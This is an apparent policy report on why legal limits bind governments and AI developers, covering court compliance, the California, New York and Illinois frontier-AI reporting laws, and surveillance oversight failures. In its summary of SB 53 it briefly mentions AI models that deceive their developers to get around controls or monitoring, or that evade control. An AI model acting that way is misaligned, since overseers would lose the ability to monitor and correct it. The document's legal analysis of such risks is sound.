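An agency can satisfy a judge without doing what the judge wanted. In 1984 a court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to issue limits on radioactive emissions. The agency's scientific advisers thought the proposed limits had no scientific basis, so its head, William Ruckelshaus, withdrew them, and the judge held him in contempt. The agency then complied by issuing limits above what the industry was already emitting, so no one had to cut emissions. An agency ordered to write rules for its own AI systems could do the same.

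Parrillo's evidence also covers only what agencies do after somebody has sued them and won. He leaves out *nonacquiescence*, in which an agency that is not under a court order declines to follow the courts' reading of a statute. The study shows that agencies often obey rulings without much fear of punishment, but it can't show that they obey statutes before a judge gets involved.

### Obedience since January 2025

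Parrillo warned that the shame of being held in contempt depends on officials believing that hardly anyone disobeys, and that partisan division could weaken it. The second Trump administration has tested both conditions. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports an Associated Press review of court records from the administration's first 15 months. District judges found that the administration was violating an order in 31 lawsuits over policy, about one in eight of those in which a court had at least temporarily blocked its actions. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in the full term of other recent administrations.

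Judges made no such finding in the other seven-eighths of the lawsuits, roughly 220. Officials may have disobeyed some orders in those cases without a formal ruling, since judges are often reluctant to issue one, but the figures aren't evidence that the administration generally ignores courts. Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 cases. In 15, a higher court allowed the policy, limited what the district judge could do about the violation, or both. A conservative lawyer quoted by Thanawala takes this as proof that the administration is "generally complying, appealing and winning". Justice Sonia Sotomayor complained in a dissent that her colleagues were rewarding noncompliance.

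Compliance with court orders is worse in individual immigration cases. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* counted 34 cases of noncompliance outside that area by March 2026, and at least 740 among detained immigrants' petitions by June. Many of the detainees had won court orders for their release. Unlike the policy suits, most of these petitions attract no national attention, so the difference fits Parrillo's theory that concern for reputation is a large part of why agencies obey courts.

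Even so, pressure from judges has changed what officials do. On October 27, 2026, immigration officers in Colorado began rearresting people moments after releasing them under court orders, and did so in about 18 cases. Officials argued that letting someone outside briefly satisfied the order. After one official had to defend the practice under oath on November 4, the agency ended it by November 9. The judge found contempt but imposed no further sanction, according to International Business Times UK's *ICE Rearrest Practice Exposed as Judge Finds Officials in Contempt*. In Minnesota, Lawfare reports, a judge ordered a government lawyer to pay $500 a day until the government complied with an earlier order. The government complied the next day, and the lawyer paid nothing.

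Baude, Bray and Levy (2026), in *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis*, find the same mix of resistance and obedience. After the government wrongly deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, the Supreme Court upheld an order to facilitate his release. Senior officials repeatedly said he would not return, but in June 2025 the government brought him back to face criminal charges. The administration's top advocate also promised the justices it would respect their judgments. Baude and colleagues reject the Justice Department's claim to have obeyed every order, but read it as an admission that open defiance would be improper.

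Of the judges who found violations in the Associated Press review, 22 were Democratic appointees and seven were Republican appointees. *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation* (Lotz, 2026) describes a September 2026 finding by a judge Trump had appointed. *Judge finds Trump administration in contempt for twice deporting asylum-seeker* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the administration had deported an asylum-seeker to El Salvador in violation of three court orders. Findings by Republican appointees are harder to dismiss as partisan, although this one came too late to prevent the deportation.

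### Why a company might obey a law that nobody enforces

Some consequences that the deterrence model leaves out can come years after the breach. A law remains valid even if a president declines to enforce it, so the companies that kept TikTok available took a legal risk. The federal government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so if a company breaks a law halfway through a four-year presidential term, the next administration has three years to sue.

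Victims can sue too. In most US states, breaking a safety statute can count as evidence of negligence, or establish it, even if no prosecutor has acted. Suppose a developer skips a legally required safety test and estimates a 1% chance that its model will help someone cause $2 billion of damage for which a court will hold the developer liable. Its expected cost is $20 million, which is 20 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

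Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors breach their duty to the company if they knowingly make it break the law, even for profit. A judge there wrote in 2011 that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Shareholders can sue the directors on the company's behalf, and directors' insurance usually excludes deliberate lawbreaking once a court has established it. If a board wrote down the calculation in the deterrence model and chose to break the law and pay the fine, the plaintiffs could use that record as evidence. The board would be much safer finding a lawyer who reads the statute narrowly, so these pressures work best when the statute is clear.

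Contracts can also make a weak law more expensive to break. Banks, hospitals and other large customers often require suppliers to comply with all applicable laws, and can cancel the contract if they don't. Under the False Claims Act, a federal contractor that knowingly makes a false statement that matters to the government's decision to pay owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. If a developer lied about its safety testing to win a $100 million contract and the whole sum counted as a loss, it could owe $300 million, and the employee who sued could receive up to $90 million. The time limit for suing is at least six years. The Justice Department can ask a court to dismiss the case, but it has to do so publicly.

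A legislature could make compliance with an AI law an express condition of payment under federal contracts. This would not deter a developer that sells nothing to the government, and it would depend on an employee who knows about the breach and is willing to risk their career to report it.

### People the president can dismiss

A company can fire its engineers but not its insurer or customers, whereas a president can dismiss many of the people who are supposed to keep agencies within the law. On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. The Inspector General Act requires the president to notify Congress 30 days before such a dismissal and to give a substantive reason specific to the case, but Trump gave no notice. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's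 *Storch v. Hegseth* recounts that the inspectors general received a two-sentence email mentioning "changing priorities", and that their agencies then cut off their access to buildings, devices and networks.

Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. The Justice Department argued that the president could remove them without preconditions because the statute puts the notice requirement and the removal power in separate sentences, with "no grammatical connection between them" (quoted in AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*). Judge Ana Reyes disagreed in September 2025, writing, "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious" (The Washington Times, 2025).

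She still refused to reinstate them. Reinstatement required them to show irreparable harm, and she held that losing the 30-day notice period did not qualify. Even if she reinstated them, the president could notify Congress and lawfully remove them a month later. She postponed their remaining claims until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in July 2026. Trump had meanwhile nominated replacements at four of the eight agencies.

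This is strong evidence against relying on internal watchdogs. The breach was public, the injured people had standing, and a judge found that the president had broken the law, yet they did not get their jobs back. Part of the problem was the remedy, which Congress could try to change by writing into the law that a dismissal without notice has no effect until 30 days after the notice arrives. That would at least give an inspector general time to finish a report. The president's lawyers would probably challenge it as a limit on his power to remove officials.

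The lawyers are vulnerable too. Parrillo's account relies partly on Justice Department litigators. The agency they defend cannot fire them, but the Justice Department can. In one case in Just Security's study, the government placed a lawyer on leave for meeting his duty to be candid with the court.

Ordinary civil servants have more protection than inspectors general. In October 2026 Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, rejected the administration's argument that the civil service law usurps presidential power (Wagner 2026, *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In July an appeals court had ruled for intelligence officers whom the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were trying to dismiss over their work on diversity programmes. The officers had no right to keep their jobs, but the agencies had to follow their own rules,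 which let the officers seek reassignment and appeal (Law & Crime, *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*). Such a procedure can delay the removal of an analyst who objects to an unlawful use of AI, giving the analyst time to alert Congress.

The president can't dismiss judges, reporters or the opposition in Congress. But they depend on insiders to learn about a secret programme, so removing a few insiders can deprive many outsiders of the information they need to act.

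If disobedience damages careers, the officials whom judges held in contempt in 2025 and 2026 should find it harder than their colleagues to win promotion, Senate confirmation or good jobs at law firms. If they do just as well, Parrillo's explanation no longer holds, at least for this generation of officials. Declassified files could test Bradley and Morrison's suggestion that government lawyers apply the law without being forced to. Files showing that lawyers rarely refused a president's requests, and that no programmes changed on their advice, would count heavily against it. For companies, strong evidence against this view would be a developer that openly ignored a clear legal duty for a year or two and lost no customers, staff or insurance cover.

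## The view that mandatory reporting can do an enforcer's work

Journalists, customers and judges can respond to a breach only if they find out about it, which often takes a leak or a lawsuit that happens to reveal it. A *reporting regime* is a law that forbids little and mainly requires disclosing information to the public or the state. Its supporters expect others to act on the information. For example, a hospital might drop a careless supplier, or a legislator might learn what needs banning. If the supporters are right, a state can change how AI developers behave without first building an agency to inspect them.

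### The case for starting with disclosure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for this view. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter safety bill. The report argues that developers know more than anyone else about their own models, so the state should make them publish what they know and ensure that outsiders can check it, an approach it calls "trust but verify".

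Mandatory reporting is appealing partly because it is cheap. A company that tests a model before release already has the results, so publishing a summary costs it little. The state also saves money by waiting for reports instead of sending out inspectors, but it saves less once somebody has to read them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that running the federal cybersecurity agency's incident-reporting scheme will cost billions of dollars over ten years, although they expect the benefits to be far larger.

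Disclosure also creates evidence. In the 1950s tobacco companies told the public that the science on smoking was uncertain, while their own research confirmed the harm. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Lawsuits eventually exposed what the tobacco companies knew, and in 1998 the four largest settled with state attorneys general for payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. A duty to publish internal research might have brought the evidence out decades earlier, though a weak duty probably would not have. The first US tobacco regulation, in 1966, required only one line on each packet, saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", although the companies knew much more.

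Publication might also change how developers compete. If they all publish their safety tests and outsiders can verify them, a developer that skips a test will stand out. Bommasani and colleagues hope this will lead to a "race to the top". Developers had a lot of room to improve in 2024, when an index of major developers gave them an average of 31% for openness about how they reduced risks.

Finally, a false statement is often easier to prove than an unsafe practice. Suppose a developer releases a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. To show that the release was unsafe, a prosecutor needs experts to estimate how much the model adds to what a biologist could learn from a library, and the developer will find experts who disagree. But if the developer has announced that an outside laboratory tested the model for two weeks, the prosecutor can ask the laboratory whether it did.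 This advantage disappears when developers make only vague statements, such as that they "take biological risk seriously", because nobody can prove such statements false.

Bommasani and colleagues don't think publication is enough without protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers. They want researchers protected because many developers' terms of service forbid safety research under threat of a ban. California has enacted whistleblower protection for AI developers' staff, but its main AI reporting law doesn't protect independent researchers.

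### SB 53, clause by clause

Newsom signed that law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a *frontier developer* as someone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

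Most of the duties concern *catastrophic risk*, a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes slow harms spread over millions of users and the "lawful activity of the federal government".

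A large developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects it must cover, including how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, uses outside evaluators and protects model weights from theft. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and how to respond when a model reaches them. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

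SB 53's strongest clause may be the one that makes it illegal for a developer to break its own framework, because it turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The clause also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that promises two weeks of testing breaks the law if it does only one, so it could promise "appropriate" testing instead, which is much harder to violate.

A frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* before or when it releases a new model. For smaller developers, the report covers only basics such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all this in the "model card" that many of them already publish. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep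 the full text for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

Frontier developers must report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

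- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

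Only the last can occur before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in California, SB 53 would not require a report until the theft had hurt someone or caused catastrophic damage.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set. This covers conduct that outsiders can hardly observe. But the public will not see the summaries or the incident reports, because both are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report on incidents, with the details anonymised and aggregated.

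The whistleblower clause protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation or a substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can sue the developer herself, and a court can award her legal fees and order temporary protection while the case continues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for concerns. The clause doesn't protect anyone who goes to a newspaper, and staff outside the safety team must rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

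Apart from these retaliation cases, only the attorney general can enforce the law. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue still has to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the section sets no penalty if it doesn't. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract might override a duty to report.

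SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations only determines who has to report, and the law doesn't limit computing power. Developers don't need anyone's approval to release a model, and no official has to read the transparency report first. If its framework allowed it, a developer could describe a grave danger in its report, release the model the same day and still comply fully with the law.

### New York and Illinois

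The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states. Two have largely followed it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. In July, Illinois enacted the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws use California's computing and revenue thresholds and its list of critical safety incidents.

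| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
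| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower clause | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

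New York's main addition is an office with the power to write rules. According to the text from the New York State Senate (2026), the office can add reporting requirements, and developers need its agreement to set their own schedules for internal-use summaries. Large developers pay its running costs, but the act does not set its staff size. The legislature made concessions to get the law passed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the provisions missing from the final version include outside audits and whistleblower protection, and that the fines were lowered.

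Under the New York act, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The section does not let the office reject a statement because a model is dangerous, even though the requirement resembles a licence. A developer that never files owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

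Illinois adds a check on whether developers tell the truth. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

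The developer still chooses its auditor and can choose a more lenient one the next year. Even the attorney general has a right only to the redacted version. The audit tests only whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audit as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

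Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard, since frontier developers operate in all three states. From 2027 the stricter deadline will probably matter most, because a developer that has told New York about an incident within 72 hours gains little by waiting 15 days to tell California. None of these laws requires federal agencies to report how they use AI, but agencies have a separate duty to publish inventories of their AI systems.

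### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best-known test of disclosure is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Beierle's *Environmental Information Disclosure* traces to a low-profile provision in a 1986 federal law. The provision requires certain manufacturing plants to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release or transfer elsewhere, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. Like SB 53, the inventory sets no limit on the activity that companies have to report.

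Reported releases of more than 300 chemicals then fell by more than 45%, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*. Many people credited publicity, but researchers could not work out how much releases would have fallen anyway, because plants that didn't have to report supplied no data for comparison.

To separate the causes another way, the economist Linda Bui combined the inventory with census data on individual oil refineries. She used differences between states' rules on toxic chemicals and examined how toxic releases changed with the regulation of other pollutants. She found that disclosure may have contributed to the decline but was not its only cause. Much of the improvement was a by-product of traditional regulation, because refineries that cleaned up to meet ordinary pollution limits also reduced their toxic releases. Refineries are only one industry, but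 this finding weakens the case for using disclosure in place of limits. AI developers face few binding limits that could produce such a by-product.

Some of the fall may also have been only on paper. The Transparency Policy Project reports that companies used different methods to estimate their releases and that the accuracy of the data remained uncertain. A plant that switched to a more favourable method could report a lower figure without releasing any less. The inventory also measured releases in pounds, without adjusting for toxicity. If a plant replaced 10,000 pounds of one solvent with 1,000 pounds of another that was 50 times as toxic, it would report a 90% reduction while the toxic load rose fivefold. The public also had to wait until April 2006 for each factory's 2004 figures.

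Evidence from related state laws is more encouraging for SB 53's framework clause. In the 1990s, 14 states required plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and write their own plans for reducing pollution, without setting strict standards. Researchers compared about 31,000 plants across the country and found that these rules had a measurable positive effect. So a duty to plan can change behaviour even if the company writes the plan, at least where the company can measure its progress in pounds of chemicals.

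The inventory also had an enforcer, the EPA, which could fine companies that didn't report. Private enforcement was weaker. The 1986 law let citizens sue, but in 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that an environmental group couldn't sue a steel company it had caught with years of missing reports. The company had filed the reports after the group gave notice of its suit, and any fine would have gone to the Treasury, so the Court held that a judgment would do nothing for the group. Under that ruling, a company that faces only private suits can wait to file its reports until a potential plaintiff notices they are missing.

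### When published information changes behaviour

Home loans show that extensive disclosure can achieve little. US lenders have to give borrowers detailed information about the risks and costs of a mortgage. Shen and colleagues count 50 different federal disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers, and conclude that the forms do not curb predatory lending. Disclosure gives a lender little reason to change unless borrowers can understand the documents, compare them with other lenders' documents and go elsewhere.

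The toxics inventory was easier to use because it gave a quantity for each chemical at each plant. Reporters could rank local factories, and studies found that heavy polluters' shares did abnormally badly. Few people will read an AI developer's risk assessment before they use a chatbot, so the readers who put pressure on developers are more likely to be large customers, insurers, journalists and rival developers. Under SB 53, they can read the transparency reports but not the incident reports. Even well-informed customers have little influence if every developer follows the same bad practice, as Shen and colleagues point out about the use of copyrighted training data.

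Readers also need figures they can compare. California's earlier privacy law required companies to publish information but set no standard form for it, and Shen and colleagues quote the verdict that the results were "functionally useless". SB 53 could have the same problem. One developer might report that a model is below its "critical" threshold for biological risk and another that its model has reached "level 3", and the law does not require the two scales to correspond. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which will help software collect them but will not make different tests comparable. The European Commission has published a common template that developers must use for training data.

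Someone must also check that the reports are accurate, as the errors on US food labels showed. AI reports are harder to check than food labels, because a laboratory can buy and test a packet of cereal but not a model that a developer uses only internally. In California, false reports will be discovered mainly through employees, outside evaluators or investigations by the attorney general. Illinois will add auditors in 2028.

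Companies can also meet a disclosure duty by saying too much. After US law required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a maker is less likely to be punished for a needless warning than for a missing one. An AI developer could similarly publish hundreds of pages listing every conceivable danger, so that readers can't tell which ones worry its own engineers.

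### Why a developer might stay silent

Shen and colleagues' objection that honest disclosure of training data can cost a developer more than a fine applies to safety reports as well. A developer that cares only about money will withhold a damaging fact when

*p* × *F* < *d* × *L*

where *p* and *F* are the chance and size of a penalty for silence, *L* is what the developer would owe if it lost a lawsuit over the underlying harm, and *d* is how much disclosure raises the chance of losing that lawsuit. Suppose *L* is $500 million and an honest report raises the chance of losing from 5% to 15%. Disclosure then costs the developer $50 million on average, while silence costs at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53. At that level of fine, the developer would report only if doing so raised its risk of losing by less than 0.2 percentage points.

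Private plaintiffs can't do much to change this calculation under the training-data law. A copyright owner would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose its data, not merely because it used her work. She could win restitution or an order to comply, but not civil penalties. She would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

Bommasani and colleagues expect disclosure to reduce litigation for companies with good safety practices, because they can point to a public record of the care they took. Both arguments can be right, because the effect of disclosure depends on how careful the developer is. Careless developers gain from hiding their practices, so a weakly enforced law will get the fullest reports from the companies that need the least oversight.

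Concealment has its own risk, because if the truth comes out, a jury may award far more against a company that knew about a danger and hid it, which increases *L* in the formula. The tobacco companies eventually paid heavily for hiding what they knew, but only after decades of profitable sales, and an executive who expects to leave in three years may accept the same gamble. A developer can also reduce the risk by not running a test, since it then has no bad result to hide, although it may break its own framework by skipping the test.

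A legislature can encourage honest reporting by raising the penalty for dishonesty or by making honesty less legally risky. SB 53 reduces the risk by keeping incident reports secret, so a plaintiff's lawyer can't request them from the state, although someone who has already sued may still be able to obtain the developer's own copy. But the secrecy also keeps the reports from the journalists, customers and researchers who are supposed to act on them, and leaves officials to act on them instead.

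Another way to get incident reports is to protect the people who make them, as US aviation does. NASA, the US space agency, collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator, and some schemes give people who report a problem limited immunity from punishment. Bommasani and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI, because even compulsory schemes can miss many events, as the reporting of vaccine reactions has shown. California, New York and Illinois offer developers no such immunity. Immunity would give a developer little reason to report an incident unless the developer was otherwise likely to be punished for it, so a state that wants to use immunity to obtain reports still needs a credible enforcer.

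## Whether agencies keep to limits in secret: surveillance and covert action

Explanations of why limits bind differ most on conduct that outsiders cannot see. Posner and Vermeule's theory predicts that officials will break a limit when the public is unlikely to find out. Goldsmith's account implies that an agency's own lawyers and inspectors should sometimes restrain it even then. Public reporting is little help because agencies can classify the reports. The best evidence comes from US intelligence work, where three secret breaches eventually became public in great detail: the wiretapping that began in 2001, the FBI's searches of intercepted messages, and the secret funding of a war in Nicaragua.

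### Wiretapping without warrants after 2001

In the mid-1970s a Senate committee found that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had been reading Americans' international telegrams for decades without warrants. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government had to persuade a judge on a special secret court that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent. The act made its own procedures and the ordinary criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of such surveillance. It allowed wiretaps without a court order in wartime, but only for 15 days after Congress declared war. An official who intentionally broke these rules faced up to five years in prison.

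The law had a court and a criminal penalty, much more than Slotkin's AI bill has. The president also had to keep the intelligence committees in Congress informed. But the court could rule only on applications the government chose to bring, and only the Justice Department could prosecute.

On October 4, 2001, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept international calls and emails without court orders when it believed one party had links to al-Qaeda. The NSA also collected bulk records of who was phoning and emailing whom, including Americans. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the programme as lawful on the day he first heard of it. John Yoo, a lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the legal opinion a month later. He argued that Congress had not clearly meant the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to restrict the president's power to conduct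 warrantless searches for national security, and that the act would be unconstitutional if it did. According to a 2009 report by five inspectors general, he did not address the act's rule allowing warrantless wiretaps for only 15 days after a declaration of war. That rule is strong evidence that Congress meant to restrict wartime wiretaps.

For about a year and a half, Yoo was the only OLC lawyer who knew of the programme, so no colleague could check his work. The vice president's counsel refused to let the NSA's own lawyers read Yoo's opinion. The surveillance court's presiding judge learned of the wiretapping in early 2002 but had no case before him that would let him rule on it. Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members of Congress briefed on the programme, could not consult his staff or a lawyer. He handwrote a letter of concern to the vice president and kept a sealed copy.

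Goldsmith took over OLC in October 2003 and concluded that parts of the programme had no legal basis. In March 2004 James Comey, standing in for Ashcroft, who was in intensive care, refused to recertify it. Two White House officials went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature, but he also refused. Bush renewed the programme anyway, with his own counsel signing in place of the attorney general. Comey, the FBI director and several others prepared to resign. Bush backed down within days and stopped the bulk collection of internet records. The warrantless interception of calls and emails continued under a new opinion from Goldsmith, which relied on Congress's authorisation of force against al-Qaeda. In July the surveillance court approved a new version of the internet collection, less than four months after Bush had stopped it.

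*The New York Times* revealed the NSA's warrantless wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for more than a year at the administration's request. One of its sources was Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who had called the paper from a pay phone. FBI agents later searched his house, but prosecutors never charged him.

Nobody was punished for the wiretapping. When the Justice Department's ethics office tried to investigate the lawyers in 2006, Bush refused its staff the security clearances they needed. The office closed the inquiry, which a new attorney general later revived. Also in 2006, a federal judge in Detroit ruled the programme illegal, but an appeals court threw the case out because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. The charity in *Al-Haramain* could prove this, but it lost because the law gave it no remedy.

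In 2008 Congress legalised much of what the NSA had been doing. WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* describes the new law as an effort to codify key parts of Bush's programme. The law also protected the telephone companies, which faced about 40 lawsuits for helping the NSA. Judges had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the government had assured the company in writing that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. One company, Qwest, had reportedly refused to hand over call records without a court order, but the immunity meant that companies that complied ended up no worse off in court than Qwest. An AI company that receives a similar letter about an unlawful use of its model may reasonably expect Congress to protect it too.

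### The FBI's searches under Section 702

Section 702 of the surveillance act, the 2008 provision that the plaintiffs in *Clapper* challenged, lets the government collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants. The government may not target Americans (here including permanent residents and US companies), but when a foreign target writes to an American, it gets both sides of the exchange. FBI staff can then search their share of the collection for an American's name or email address. Under the court-approved rules, a search must be meant to find foreign intelligence, reasonably tailored to that aim, and based on specific facts suggesting it will succeed. Until 2024, the FBI could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes.

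Several bodies enforce this limit. The surveillance court reviews the rules every year and can end or restrict the programme, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division check the FBI's searches and report violations to the court and to Congress. The FBI has had its own audit office since 2020.

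These lawyers noticed a sharp rise in improper searches from about 2016, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Many FBI staff had fundamentally misunderstood the rules. In March 2017, against the advice of its general counsel's office, the FBI ran searches on more than 70,000 phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and systems. The court ruled in 2018 that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches.

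The worst figures came after that ruling. A later court opinion counted more than 278,000 improper searches, mostly from 2020 and early 2021. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* lists some of the subjects: people arrested in the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 6 riot, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. The Justice Department found that only eight of the identifiers in the donor search had enough of a foreign connection to justify searching for them.

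| Year | FBI searches about Americans | Improper searches that reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | No published count | More than 70,000 in March alone |
| 2021 | 3,394,053, counting repeats | More than 278,000, including some from 2020 |
| 2022 | 119,383 different search terms | About 4% in an internal audit after the 2021 rule changes |
| 2023 | 57,094 different search terms | No comparable figure |
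| 2024 | 5,518 different search terms | 1.34% in the year from April 2024 |
| 2025 | 7,413 different search terms | About 1% since the 2024 law |

From 2022, each year's total covers December to November. The totals include searches that followed the rules, and the counting method exaggerates some changes. Since 2022 the FBI has counted each search term once, however often its staff use it. If one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, all 50 count as searches about Americans, and if one term breaks the rules, all 50 count as improper. The 2021 total is also unusual. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) attributes almost all the searches in the first half of that year to one user, who was looking for possible victims of Russian hackers.

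The percentages are also hard to compare. Older audits sampled a few FBI offices, while the Justice Department now reviews every search that the FBI identifies as about an American. From December 2023 to May 2024, 5.29% of all FBI searches broke the rules, but the figure would have been 1.61% without one confused analyst.

Several changes came before the fall in numbers. In 2021 the FBI altered its software so that a general search no longer included Section 702 data unless the user asked for it. That year the FBI also began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches, and in 2023 it extended this to all batches. In April 2024 Congress wrote many of the FBI's new rules into law. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search about an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days.

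No prosecutor is known to have charged anyone over an improper search. Since 2023, FBI staff who repeatedly break the rules through carelessness have faced retraining, loss of access or a move to another job, and the bureau's Inspection Division investigates anyone suspected of breaking them deliberately.

One statutory duty had no effect for years despite all this oversight. In 2018 Congress required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of certain searches about Americans in criminal cases unrelated to national security. By September 2023 the FBI had never applied for one, although the government had reported a few cases in which it should have. Congress then banned most searches done only to find evidence of a crime.

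#### The watchdogs in 2026

The oversight has weakened since 2024. The FBI's audit office has been short of staff since it opened, and in 2025 the FBI eliminated the position of office head and moved the office into the Inspection Division. Searches about politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told the oversight board that operational need and greater familiarity with the rules probably explained the increase. The deputy director must approve searches about politicians and journalists. Dan Bongino, who took that post in March 2025, declined the inspector general's request for an interview.

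The oversight board is a small agency that Congress set up to review counterterrorism programmes. Trump fired its Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it with one member. Its staff therefore produced its 2026 report without a vote by a full board. James (2026) notes in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the president gave no cause for firing two of the members. Those two sued. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* that their lawyer told an appeals court in November 2026 that Congress had meant the board to be independent of the president.

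In March 2026 the surveillance court ordered agencies to re-engineer tools that filter data about Americans, according to official talking points reported by The American Prospect (2026). Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported that the opinion was still secret in September, almost two weeks after the 2024 law's deadline for declassifying it. A judge also ordered the Justice Department in March to disclose some of its records of earlier violations, and Eddington (2026), in *Trump DOJ Continues To Withhold FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records*, found it still withholding records in April.

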